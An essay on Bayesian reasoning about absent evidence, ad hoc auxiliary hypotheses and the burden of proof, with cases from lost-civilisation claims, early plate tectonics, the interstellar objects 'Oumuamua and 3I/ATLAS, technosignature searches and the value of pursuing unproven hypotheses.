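Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, describes rescuing a hypothesis with an auxiliary assumption as a trade-off. The auxiliary can make the evidence more probable, but the hypothesis and the auxiliary together are almost always less probable than the hypothesis alone. In one example, a creationist who believes that the Earth is 12,000 years old says that God planted dinosaur fossils to test our faith. If God did, we would certainly expect to find fossils. But Wilcox gives only a 1% chance that God would do this, even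 if the Earth were that young, and a 50% chance of finding such fossils if the Earth is old. If the creationist has no other explanation, the fossils' likelihood ratio for a young Earth over an old one is 0.01/0.5, or 1/50.

Missing traces work in the same way. Suppose a civilisation could have escaped detection only if all its towns were on land that is now under the sea, it never traded with people inland, and its crops died out with it. Give each condition a probability of 0.1 if the civilisation existed, and assume that they are independent. Then

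$$P(\text{no traces} \mid H) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If the prior probability of H was 1%, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 0.001 = \frac{1}{99{,}000}$$

or about 1 in 100,000.

Someone could instead build the three conditions into the hypothesis and propose a civilisation that was entirely coastal, isolated and unlucky with its crops. This version predicts the lack of traces perfectly, so the null result doesn't count against it. But its prior probability is only 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, so the answer is the same.

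The null result therefore lowers the hypothesis's probability because the three conditions are improbable, and that improbability should be counted only once. A sceptic who starts at 1%, lowers the odds a thousandfold because nobody has found traces, and then lowers them another thousandfold because the three conditions are far-fetched will wrongly reach about 1 in 100 million. A defender who stays at 1% because the three conditions would explain the null result makes the opposite mistake of not counting their improbability at all.

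The penalty also depends on how the explanations fit together.

| How the conditions combine | Chance of no traces if H is true | Probability of H, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All three must hold, and they are independent | 0.001 | 0.001% |
| All three must hold, but they always occur together | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Any one is enough, and they are independent | 0.271 | 0.27% |

A long list of excuses helps a hypothesis if each excuse could explain all the missing traces by itself, because every addition makes their absence less surprising. It hurts the hypothesis if each excuse explains only some of the missing traces, because the defender then needs all of the excuses to be true.

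### Evidence for the excuse

Defenders can reduce the penalty by finding evidence for an auxiliary. If they showed that one of the three conditions in the example held, its probability would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the probability that the civilisation existed would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

This works only if we have independent evidence for the auxiliary. Elliott Sober requires that we have reason to accept auxiliaries without assuming that the hypothesis under test, or its rival, is true, and without relying on the observation we are using as the test. Otherwise every hypothesis could pass. Once we know that nobody has found any ruins, we know that "either there was no civilisation or nobody has found its ruins" is true. If we add the hypothesis that there was a civilisation, it follows that nobody has found its ruins, so the hypothesis would seem to predict its own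 lack of evidence.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed how a new hypothesis can rescue a theory. Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require, so he proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but astronomers never found it. His motive was the same both times, and both proposals could be checked. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, argues that wanting to save a theory is not in itself a fault. He calls an auxiliary hypothesis *ad hoc* when it merely explains away a failure and brings no independent prediction or other explanatory gain.

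Boudry is even more suspicious of excuses that people can use without limit. Some parapsychologists have suggested that sceptical observers give off a negative force that cancels psychic powers, which could explain the failure of any carefully controlled experiment. He also objects to excuses that people invoke only when a prediction fails. An astrologer might blame a failed forecast on the unknown moment of conception, but never mention conception when a forecast based on the date of birth succeeds.

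By these standards, the rising sea is a respectable explanation. Geologists established the rise independently of any claim about lost civilisations, and it limits where the missing towns could be. A cataclysm that destroyed every town is less convincing because it should have destroyed other things too, yet thousands of Ice Age camps survive. A defender would have to explain why it destroyed the towns but not these camps.

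The claim that experts suppress the evidence is harder to test, because if it is true we can't trust the people who report the results. Roush (2005), in *Testability and Candor*, says that a theory lacks "candor" when it bears on whether its own tests are reliable. Roush thinks we should be suspicious of such theories by default, but that the problem disappears if we have independent evidence about the tests. Leaked excavation records, for example, could show that archaeologists had hidden a city. There can also be evidence against suppression. Archaeologists published the finds that overturned their own views about the first Americans and the builders of Göbekli Tepe, which we wouldn't expect if they routinely hid awkward discoveries. Anyone who cites those discoveries but dismisses archaeologists' null results is using suppression as an excuse as selectively as Boudry's astrologer used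 his.

Pigliucci and Boudry apply a similar rule to the burden of proof. If sceptics show that certain evidence should exist if a hypothesis were true, its defenders must supply either the evidence or an "independently motivated explanation" for its absence. Such an explanation meets the burden, but it only removes an objection and gives no reason to believe the hypothesis. They reject claims that UFO visits are covered up by governments, the Illuminati or the aliens themselves, calling them "blatantly ad hoc".

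### The missing blueschist

Geologists have a similar dispute about when plate tectonics began, with proposed dates ranging from about 4 billion years ago to less than 1 billion. Much of the argument concerns rocks such as blueschist, which forms when one plate slides beneath another and carries fairly cool rock to great depth. *An absentee note for ancient blueschist* (Morton, 2016) reports that no known blueschist is more than 800 million years old. Either the plates weren't moving in the modern way before then, or older blueschist is missing for some other reason.

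The geologist Robert Stern thinks the gaps in the record are real. Brewer describes two of Stern's arguments that the evidence would have survived. One compares blueschist with ophiolites, which are pieces of ocean floor thrust up onto land, and with rocks formed under extremely high pressure. All three kinds become common and rare at the same times, which should not happen if erosion had destroyed the older examples, because erosion should affect each kind differently. However, some other process might have destroyed all three equally.

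Stern's other argument uses still older rocks. *The Orosirian (1800–2050 Ma) plate tectonic episode* (Stern, 2023) lists eight kinds of evidence that plates were moving about 2 billion years ago, including seven ophiolites of roughly that age. Similar evidence is plentiful from the past billion years but largely missing from 1.6 to 1 billion years ago. If rocks from before and after the gap survived, rocks from the gap should have survived too, unless conditions then were unusually destructive. Archaeologists can make the same argument about the Ice Age, since camps survive from thousands of years before Hancock's catastrophe.

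Stern's opponents have proposed several auxiliary hypotheses to explain the missing blueschist. Erosion may have removed the old blueschist, or a hotter Earth may have recycled its crust faster and destroyed it. Others think it never formed. The geologists Richard Palin and Richard White argued in 2015 that ancient ocean crust came from a hotter mantle, so it had a different composition and would have turned into other rocks under the conditions that form blueschist today. Geologists can check this explanation by studying old lavas and modelling which minerals they would form, so it is much better than saying the blueschist must have disappeared somehow.

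Stern believes plates were moving 2 billion years ago, yet he acknowledges that nobody has found blueschist from that time either. He cites the suggestion that the zones where plates sank were warmer then. If plates could move without leaving blueschist, its absence from the following period is weak evidence that they had stopped. The lack of ophiolites from that period is better evidence, because ophiolites do survive from the earlier episode.

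He also has evidence that doesn't depend on missing traces. Sinking plates carry water into the mantle, so if they stopped, molten rock should have become drier. Granites formed from dry magma are unusually common in the gap. Stern looks for such evidence partly because of a rule that other geologists call Burke's Law, under which we should assume that plate tectonics, since it operates today, has operated almost since the Earth formed until we have evidence that it did not. This puts the burden of proof on him. The presumption seems weak, though, because Venus, Mars and Jupiter's moon Io are, as he notes, all geologically active without moving plates.

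### Belief or inquiry?

Brewer uses this dispute to challenge the view that absence is strong evidence only when we would very probably have found a trace. This condition is seldom met for events billions of years ago, so geologists who followed the view strictly might ignore missing rocks altogether. Under Brewer's alternative, the "Pragmatic View", they should treat the absence as evidence because doing so leads them to investigate the auxiliary assumptions. Stern's argument gives them reason to study whether erosion affects different rocks differently and whether destructive processes were equally strong at all times. His opponents have to explain why the rocks are missing.

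This is a good argument for investigating, but it doesn't show that anyone should believe Stern. A null result with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 is weak evidence, however much useful research it leads to. Brewer says scientists should "act as if" the hypothesis is true, and compares this with the Bayesian idea that a person's degree of belief is their willingness to bet on something. But a geologist can spend a year working out what would follow if plate tectonics began late without being willing to bet that it did. Palin and White did valuable work on the auxiliaries while arguing that the missing blueschist does not date the start of plate tectonics.

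Brewer is right that such research can later justify belief. Suppose geologists think the detection probability *d* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95. The average is 0.5, so a null result halves the odds. If they then learn, from studying how rocks survive and without searching again, that *d* is 0.95, the same null result divides the original odds by 20. If they learn that *d* is 0.05, the null result hardly changes the odds.

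### Writing to the zookeepers

The zoo hypothesis looks like the hardest of these explanations to test, because it says that somebody is deliberately preventing us from finding evidence. It also requires every civilisation to hide, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If each independently has a 90% chance of hiding, the chance that all of them hide is 35% for ten civilisations and 0.003% for a hundred. The chance would fall much less if one early civilisation made the rest obey. Thomas Hair argued in 2011 that the first civilisation could influence all later ones in this way, but Duncan Forgan questioned that result.

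De Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, suggested inviting any aliens watching us to reply. Close observers would presumably monitor our radio and television, so ordinary stations could broadcast the invitation, perhaps with a request for help. This would be cheap and would reveal nothing that our existing broadcasts hadn't. De Magalhães thinks that a reply is unlikely and that aliens are probably not watching us.

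If no reply came, de Magalhães says, nobody may be listening, or the watchers may have missed the message or chosen to ignore it. Ignoring a request for help would change how we should think of them, since they would have refused us rather than merely left us alone. De Magalhães concludes that, for the foreseeable future, the lack of a response would not imply that nobody is watching.

That is correct if "imply" means "prove", but silence would still be evidence. If watchers would answer with probability *r*, and nobody else could send a convincing reply, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 − *r*. For watchers who have ignored us for thousands of years, *r* might be 0.01, and silence would then lower the odds by only 1%. Some writers have suggested a more specific version of the hypothesis that is easier to test, in which the aliens are waiting for us to make contact first. If that gave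 a 90% chance of a reply to a clear invitation, silence would divide the odds of this version by ten. But if the aliens would never answer, silence would be certain and a message could not test the hypothesis.

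## When an unexplained object or signal turns up, who has to explain it?

Percival Lowell saw fine straight lines on Mars through his telescope in Arizona and concluded that its inhabitants had dug canals to carry water from the polar ice. By 1906 he considered it "certain" that beings of some sort lived there, and *The New York Times* announced "absolute proof". Photographs from spacecraft later showed no canals; Lowell's eye and brain had joined faint, scattered markings into lines.

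Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, presents Lowell as misled by something he didn't know about, since psychologists were only beginning to study how people see patterns. That may be fair to Lowell in 1895, when he first argued for the canals, but it is too kind to him in 1906. In 1903, J. E. Evans and the astronomer Walter Maunder asked schoolboys in Greenwich to copy pictures of Mars that contained no canals, and boys sitting at certain distances drew straight lines anyway.

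Someone who doubted the canals on Mars in 1895 might have had no better explanation. Astronomers have argued since 2017 about whether doubters need to provide one.

### 'Oumuamua

In October 2017 the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii detected 'Oumuamua, the first object known to have come from another star system. Astronomers could observe it for only about two months, and several things about it puzzled them. Its brightness varied so much as it turned that it was probably shaped like a cigar or a pancake. As it left, something besides gravity was pushing it away from the Sun. Escaping gas often pushes comets this way, but the Spitzer space telescope found none of the carbon gases that a comet should give off. Pan-STARRS had also found it so soon that either the astronomers had been very lucky or such objects were far more common than most models predicted.

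The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb argued that 'Oumuamua was a light sail, a thin sheet built to be pushed by sunlight. The extra push weakened with the square of the distance from the Sun, as the pressure of sunlight does. In his 2021 book *Extraterrestrial*, Loeb estimated that about one in a trillion natural comets would look like this. He multiplied one in a million for its shape, rotation and brightness by one in a thousand for its steady spin and another one in a thousand for its smooth acceleration.

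This calculation repeats both mistakes from the Sally Clark case. Loeb should not have multiplied the probabilities of a steady spin and a smooth path as if they were independent. Uneven jets of gas would change a comet's spin and make its path jerk, so a comet without such jets would have both a steady spin and a smooth path. Even if the answer were right, it would not be the probability that 'Oumuamua was a comet.

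A team from the International Space Science Institute replied in 2019 that 'Oumuamua could be natural. Water vapour might have pushed it without being detected, because no observations had been sensitive enough. The team suggested that the object contained little carbon because it had repeatedly passed close to its original star. In *The ‘Oumuamua Controversy*, the philosopher Christopher Cowie (2021) points out that this reply is weak, because it requires about ten times less carbon dioxide than anyone has measured in a comet and there is no evidence for those earlier passages. The team also listed the object's shape, rotation and origin as open questions. So it had shown that a natural explanation was possible, which Loeb had never denied.

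Each side thought the other had more to prove. Loeb called it "very presumptuous" to assume that we are the only intelligence in the cosmos, and quoted Sherlock Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after you eliminate the impossible must be true. The Institute's team said that claims of an artificial origin were "not justified" given what astronomers know about small bodies and how planets form.

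Cowie puts the burden of proof on Loeb. However improbable an ordinary comet is, Loeb still has to show that the prior probability of an alien artefact is not negligible, and that no unfamiliar natural explanation would do better. Cowie's longer 2023 paper, *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, illustrates the first requirement with a man who comes home and hears church music. His grandfather loved church music, so his presence would explain it perfectly, but he died long ago, so the prior probability that he is there is negligible.

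Cowie also argues that an artificial origin can compete with a natural one only if we can be confident that the Galaxy contains many technological species. Since we are very unsure about that, he concludes that it can't compete. This requirement is too strict. Suppose you thought there was a 5% chance that the Galaxy has so many abandoned sails that finding one would be no surprise. You would be far from confident, but your prior for a sail would be high enough that good evidence could make it the more likely explanation. Cowie is right that Loeb needs an argument for such a prior. General optimism about alien life isn't enough, because even if a million species each launched a probe like Voyager 2, we would probably never come across one of the probes.

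The sail explanation also has problems. A sail would have to face the Sun throughout to get a smooth push, but 'Oumuamua's changes in brightness show that it was tumbling. If sails drift around at random, they would also have to be very common for Pan-STARRS to find one so soon. But in 2020 Pan-STARRS spotted another object with no tail that sunlight was pushing, and it turned out to be an old rocket booster. This shows that a thin artificial object can behave roughly as Loeb describes.

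### Explanations nobody has thought of

Holmes's maxim is reliable only if the list of possible explanations is complete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists often fail to think of every plausible theory. They repeatedly chose the best theory they could think of, and later scientists thought of another that fitted the same evidence at least as well. Stanford calls the theories they missed unconceived alternatives, and some of his main examples come from nineteenth-century ideas about heredity.

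Leaving out one possible explanation can matter a lot, as an example with some invented numbers shows. Suppose there are three possible explanations for 'Oumuamua, and that Loeb's figure of one in a trillion is right for the first.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of what astronomers saw | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet of a familiar kind | About 0.99 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001% |
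| Natural object of an unfamiliar kind | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Light sail | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1% |

If we leave out the unfamiliar natural object, the same numbers make a light sail about 100,000 times more probable than a comet. Loeb's case therefore depends heavily on whether he has considered every natural explanation. To dispute the numbers, he would need reasons to think that unfamiliar natural objects are much rarer than assumed here or much less likely to look like 'Oumuamua.

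*Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* suggests that the less we know about a field, the more possible explanations we should expect to have missed. Engineers trying to explain why a bridge collapsed can list nearly all the possible causes, whereas physicists working on fundamental laws cannot. Small objects from other star systems fall somewhere in between. The astronomer Karen Meech told Cowie that her colleagues had hardly ever studied objects as small as 'Oumuamua, because they are so faint. She also cited Pan, a small moon of Saturn whose bizarre shape nobody could explain until researchers simulated how it might have formed.

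A new natural explanation appeared after Loeb's book. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that cosmic rays had turned some of the water in 'Oumuamua's ice into hydrogen, which escaped as the ice warmed. The escaping hydrogen could have pushed the object without producing a visible tail. Loeb and a colleague objected that the escaping gas would have cooled the ice too much for this to work. Even if they are right, the proposal shows that the list of natural explanations was incomplete in 2021.

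Sceptics who appeal to unconceived alternatives can explain any observation as "something natural that nobody has thought of", just as others could explain it as "aliens", and on its own neither explanation predicts anything. Cowie replies that unconceived alternatives have a good record. In 1967 radio astronomers half-seriously considered aliens as the source of a regular pulse, which turned out to come from a spinning neutron star. In 2015 some people suggested alien megastructures to explain the odd dimming of the star KIC 8462852, which astronomers now mostly attribute to dust. No alien explanation has been confirmed. But this record supports unconceived alternatives only in similar cases. It would be much less use to a sceptic trying to explain a radio message that contained a description of its senders.

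### 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 a survey telescope detected 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object. The second, 2I/Borisov, had plainly been a comet. Within weeks Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations in favour of a technological origin for the new object. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said the object was by far most likely natural, probably a comet. In the terms used earlier, they proposed the hypothesis for pursuit but did not accept it.

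One consideration was that 3I/ATLAS would pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Hibberd and colleagues calculated how likely each planet was to be so near the object's path at the right time, and multiplied the results:

$$0.0553 \times 0.0397 \times 0.0220 \approx 0.00005$$

or about 0.005%. However, they chose these planets after they knew the orbit. There are 56 ways to pick three planets out of eight, so if each trio had the same chance, the probability of a match with at least one trio could be as high as 0.3%. They could also have looked for many other kinds of coincidence. And the "close" approach to Venus was at 97 million kilometres, more than twice the distance at which Venus regularly passes the Earth.

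Hibberd and colleagues also found it significant that the object stayed far from the Earth and would be behind the Sun from our point of view when it was best placed to brake. They suggested that its makers might want to stay hidden. But if a close pass by a planet can be read as interest and a distant one as stealth, almost any route through the Solar System would fit their hypothesis.

Two of the other considerations depended on 3I/ATLAS not being a comet. If it had no gas around it, its brightness implied a solid body about 20 kilometres across, and astronomers should have found about a million smaller objects before one that big. If it was a comet, a cloud of gas and dust was making a much smaller body look large. Astronomers soon saw the cloud, and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (August 2025) reports that the observations strongly supported a comet.

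The paper predicted that if the object or a probe from it was coming to Earth, the best time to arrive would be between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Nothing came, but this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an alien craft might not have been meant to visit.

Searches for radio signals were a better test. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a transmitter on 3I/ATLAS at its closest to the Earth could have been about 20 billion times weaker than one at the nearest star and still have looked as bright. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) used the Allen Telescope Array for *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) found no credible narrowband signals between 1 and 12 gigahertz. A Chinese team also observed it with FAST, a 500-metre dish.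 Their paper, *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026), accepts that the evidence favoured a comet, but notes that interstellar objects are rare and soon gone. These searches would have missed a silent or broken probe.

In June 2026 the South China Morning Post's *Our latest interstellar visitor has no signs of alien tech, scientists say* (2026) reported that astronomers had found no technosignatures from 3I/ATLAS. They still considered the search worthwhile, according to Mogensen's *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (2026). The claim that the object was a probe stayed in the headlines, although International Business Times UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) reported that NASA dismissed the claim and that the object could be a relic 12 billion years old. Loeb had by then co-written *When Should Science Act on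 an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026), which treats the object's cometary activity as established. In late 2026 astronomers still classed 3I/ATLAS as a comet.

### What a detection would have to show

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, worked out what someone who attributes a discovery to aliens has to assume. They imagine a test that gives each target, such as a planet, a positive or negative result. The true positive probability, *t*, is the chance that the test detects aliens where they exist. The confounding positive probability, *c*, is the chance that a confounder produces a positive result, whether or not aliens are there as well. If a share *f* of targets have aliens, the probability of a positive result from a random target is

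$$c + (1-c)\,f\,t$$

If there are no aliens anywhere, it is just *c*. Kipping and Wright treat every value of *f* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its average is one half. The Bayes factors in favour of aliens after testing one target are therefore

$$\text{positive result: } 1 + \frac{t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{negative result: } 1 - \frac{t}{2}$$

If *t* is 0.8, a positive result multiplies the odds of aliens by about 41 when *c* is 0.01, by 4.6 when *c* is 0.1, and by only 1.4 when *c* is 0.5. A negative result multiplies them by 0.6 in every case.

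Kipping and Wright then describe three difficulties. Since nobody knows what aliens can do, aliens could explain anything. If a test counts anything aliens could have caused as a positive result, every target passes, so *c* and the Bayes factor are both 1. Aliens could also evade any search, which makes *t* zero and again gives a Bayes factor of 1. Researchers might try to avoid both problems by looking for something nature could not produce, but they don't know everything nature can produce.

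Kipping and Wright recommend looking for things that no *known* natural process or human activity could produce. Researchers can often estimate *c* and *t* for this kind of test because they don't have to guess how aliens behave. But a positive result shows only that the cause is something new. To conclude that aliens were the cause, researchers still have to compare that explanation with undiscovered natural causes.

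Let *u* be the prior probability that the cause is an undiscovered natural one, given that no known process is responsible. Assuming that nothing supernatural is involved, the probability of aliens is then 1 − *u*. Even if researchers are certain that they have ruled out every known process, the odds of aliens can be no better than

$$\frac{1-u}{u}$$

To reach odds of *O* to 1, they therefore need

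$$u < \frac{1}{1+O}$$

For odds of ten to one, *u* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. For a hundred to one, it must be below 1%. Better telescopes can't remove this limit if they only make researchers more certain that the object is strange.

Anyone who says that a strange object is probably alien therefore also has to support a claim about how well scientists understand nature. It would be very hard to defend a *u* below 9% for 'Oumuamua, because it was the first object of its kind anyone had seen.

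The bound depends on an assumption that Kipping and Wright state in their derivation, that the data do not help to distinguish aliens from undiscovered natural causes. Sometimes they would. Suppose *u* is 99.9%, but the discovery is a laser flashing out the first hundred digits of pi, which is a million times more probable if aliens are responsible. The odds of aliens are then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1{,}000$$

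Kipping and Wright reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider *u* to be very small for an information-rich radio message, so the bound is much less of an obstacle there than for an odd acceleration or an unexpected gas, where it is serious.

To measure *c* for UFO reports, the rate at which witnesses see craft that aren't there, researchers would have to test witnesses somewhere they know to be free of aliens. If alien craft can appear anywhere, no such place exists, so researchers can't measure *c* without first assuming that the believers are wrong.

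### Ten thousand positive results

A survey of many planets might seem to solve the problem, but Kipping's 2026 paper shows that more data may not be enough. He imagines a perfect detector that always recognises a particular sign of life, such as a mixture of gases, and never malfunctions. Natural processes can produce the same sign on a share *c* of planets, and nobody knows how large *c* is. He therefore gives both *c* and the share of planets with life a diffuse prior, one that spreads its probability over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the simplest version every value is equally likely. If *n* out of *N* planets show the sign, the Bayes factor in favour of life is

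$$\frac{1}{N-n+1} + \frac{1}{N-n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

If no planets show it, only the last term remains. Nine planets are then enough for a Bayes factor of ten against life, the usual threshold for "strong" evidence. If every planet shows it, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows extremely slowly. Twenty-five planets, all positive, give a Bayes factor of less than four. To reach ten, astronomers would need 12,366 planets, all positive. With two other diffuse priors, they would need 44 trillion or 67 trillion.

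The number is so large because the prior allows for a natural process that produces the sign on nearly every planet, which would explain an unbroken run of positive results just as well as life would. Fourteen positive planets would be enough if astronomers could show that *c* was no higher than 0.9, but they would need 83 if they could only show that it was below 0.99. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify choosing one limit over another. His result is a good reason to study how planets produce these gases without life, since even a rough upper limit on *c* would save thousands of observations.

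By the usual 95% limit, perfect null results from nine planets rule out only the possibility that more than about 28% of such planets have life. They count so heavily against life here because the uniform prior sets the expected share of planets with life at half. For the same reason, one positive result out of 25 would favour *no* life by nearly 13 to 1. Either result should barely change the view of someone who expected life on one planet in a million.

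As a remedy, Kipping proposes dividing the planets into two groups that differ in how often they have life but not in how often non-biological processes produce the same sign. Suppose that 12 of 24 planets show the sign. If astronomers treat them as a single group, the Bayes factor is about 0.7, slightly against life. If they had divided the planets in advance, and all 12 positive results came from one group of 12, the same formulas would give a Bayes factor of more than 30,000 in favour of life. If non-biological processes produce the sign at the same rate in both groups, they can't be producing it on almost all the planets in one group and almost none in the other.

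In a survey of 24 planets, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of totals (24%) would be strong evidence for life. With at least 76 planets, more than half of the possible pairs would be. Some pairs are much more likely than others, so these figures don't mean that a survey of 24 planets has a 24% chance of finding life.

Kipping recognises that finding two suitable groups may be impossible. Astronomers could compare warm planets with frozen ones, but these would also differ in their chemistry and in the natural processes that can be mistaken for life. He tentatively suggests comparing Earth-like planets that have a habitable neighbour with those that don't, because life might spread between neighbours on rocks. This relies on life being able to make the journey, and astronomers don't know whether they can find enough such pairs. The method can't help with 'Oumuamua either, because it compares groups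 and 'Oumuamua is a single object.

### Scales for reporting a discovery

Some scientists want to replace the single question of whether somebody has proved the case with a series of smaller ones. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale. It has seven steps:

1. Detect a possible sign of life.
2. Rule out contamination.
3. Show that life could produce the sign in that environment.
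4. Show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
5. Find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Rule out other explanations that people have proposed since the announcement.
7. Predict how the life should behave, and observe it doing so.

At the sixth step, critics have to propose specific alternatives, and the people who claim to have found life have to test them. The steps also let a team report progress without announcing that it has found life.

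In 2023 Peter Vickers and colleagues objected that such claims remain vulnerable to unconceived alternatives. The fourth step covers only *known* sources, so a discovery can pass it because scientists haven't studied the subject for long. The gas phosphine shows how this could happen. In 2020 researchers proposed it as a sign of life, saying that no known process without life would imitate it on a rocky planet. Others then reported traces of it on Venus, and further work suggested several ways that volcanoes or chemical reactions could make it. (Astronomers also dispute whether Venus has any phosphine.)

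Vickers and colleagues want scientists to assess how thoroughly they have explored the possible explanations for a potential sign of life. They think that in most cases the exploration has not been very thorough, and they doubt that anyone can put a reliable number on the unexplored explanations. Instead, they recommend the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which describes its confidence in words based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This avoids false precision, but a rating of "medium confidence" can't be used to determine whether Kipping and Wright's *u* is above or below 9%.

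The Rio scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter devised in 2000 for possible alien signals, runs from 0 to 10. It multiplies the importance of a discovery by the credibility of the report. The score helps journalists judge how much excitement a report warrants, but only the credibility part bears on the burden of proof. A middling score could mean either a solid discovery of modest importance or a doubtful one of great importance.

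*The Loeb Scale* (2025) introduced Loeb and colleagues' own scale for interstellar objects. It put Borisov at Level 0, an ordinary natural object, and 3I/ATLAS at Level 4, the point at which researchers should formally consider technology. Szocik and Loeb stress that a level is a reason to make further observations, not a probability of alien origin. That distinction is easy to miss, and they warn that missing it could lead to false alarms. They also say that an object should lose its special priority once natural explanations adequately account for it. *The Loeb Scale* had justified Level 4 partly by the lack of cometary gas and the object's apparent size, so by that rule 3I/ATLAS should have moved down when astronomers established that it was an active comet.

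## Can a hypothesis deserve investigation before it deserves belief?

If scientists worked only on ideas they already had good reason to believe, they would never collect the evidence that could make a new idea believable. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. He argued that scientists can reasonably work on a theory even if its rivals have more support. Fischer traces the modern debate about pursuit to this distinction in *Scientific Promise* (2026).

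One of Laudan's examples was John Dalton's atomic theory. The leading chemical theory of the time, which had a century of support, held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. Dalton's theory faced serious problems, but its prediction that substances combine in definite ratios gave chemists a great deal to measure. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) describes how many nineteenth-century chemists used Dalton's theory in their research but were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

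Laudan thought it is always rational to pursue whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new theory has no record to judge, so the first people to work on it need some other reason to pursue it. Laudan's rule is even less help with an unobserved civilisation, since nobody has solved any problems by assuming one existed.

In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) borrow a more useful approach from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. They weigh what researchers can expect to learn against the resources the work will require. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson were unusually well placed because they expected to learn a lot whether they found the particle or ruled it out. At the other extreme, no possible result of a search for a civilisation that left no traces would change the odds that it existed. Kipping and Wright call such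 experiments "impotent".

### Useful speculation

According to the philosopher Peter Achinstein, people speculate when they introduce an assumption without knowing that there is evidence for it. *Speculation*, Schindler's review of Achinstein's book on the subject, describes three views that Achinstein rejects. Isaac Newton said that scientists should not speculate, although he speculated himself. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed speculation as long as scientists test it, and Paul Feyerabend allowed it without limits. Achinstein objects to Whewell and Popper's view because it gives no guidance about when scientists must do the testing.

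Achinstein thinks the right standards for speculation depend on the aims and knowledge of the person speculating and of the person judging. Schindler complains that Achinstein never makes those standards clear. This is a serious gap for disputes about lost civilisations, because Hancock and his critics have different aims and each side could declare itself the winner.

In *Science & Speculation*, Currie (2021) judges a speculation by its purpose, such as suggesting an experiment, showing that something is possible, or connecting known facts. In earlier work, he and Kim Sterelny called speculation "idle" when it doesn't help direct further research. Extinct's *Wild Thing* describes his view that researchers may speculate more boldly about the past when traces are scarce. Currie still expects the speculation to help researchers find evidence, so scarce traces don't excuse every story about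 a vanished civilisation.

Schmidt and Frank meet this condition, even though they doubt that an earlier industrial species existed. They worked out which chemical traces could distinguish industry from a natural change in climate. They also had an astronomical reason for asking, because people who use the Drake equation usually assume that Earth has produced only one technological civilisation. If a planet can produce several in succession, one of the equation's factors could be greater than one. Their list of traces could also help scientists who drill into Mars or Venus.

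By-products like these are a good reason to pursue a hypothesis only if people wouldn't have done the work anyway. Chemists already study how plastic decays because they are worried about pollution. The Silurian hypothesis gives them a reason to ask what happens to plastic over millions of years, so only that part of the research counts in favour of pursuing it.

Hancock has done less to make his hypothesis usable. In a reply to the Society for American Archaeology, he complains that archaeologists have not tried to mount a targeted search for his civilisation. Christopher Hale answers in a hostile essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The illusory search for a lost civilisation*, that Hancock seems to have no idea where the civilisation was, or how its people ate, made tools or buried their dead. Hancock does name some possible homelands, but they include the Americas, Antarctica, India and the drowned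 land around Indonesia. He would have a better case for a search if he chose a particular stretch of seabed and said what he expected divers to find there.

### A cheap search and an expensive one

We can estimate whether a search is worth its cost by multiplying the value of a discovery by the chance of making one. Let *V* be the value of finding a civilisation, *B* the value of everything else the researchers learn, and *C* the cost. With *d* as the detection probability, the expected net value of the search is

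$$P(H) \times d \times V + B - C$$

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that an earlier industrial civilisation existed, and a 1% chance that a search would find it if it did. The search then has a one in 100,000 chance of success. If a discovery would be worth $10 billion, the search has an expected value of $100,000 before we subtract its cost or add the value of any by-products.

Researchers could carry out the search by testing sediment that another team has already drilled for climate research, or by sending out a new drilling expedition.

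| | Added to an existing survey | Dedicated expedition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected value of a discovery | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Net value without by-products | +$50,000 | −$19.9 million |

Every number here is a guess, including the costs. The value of a discovery is the hardest to defend, because discoveries like this have no market price. If it were $1 billion, even the cheap search would lose $40,000, but it would still be better than the expensive one. That ranking holds for any value we choose. Duerr and Fischer state the general rule that if two projects offer the same expected gain, the one that takes less effort is more worth pursuing.

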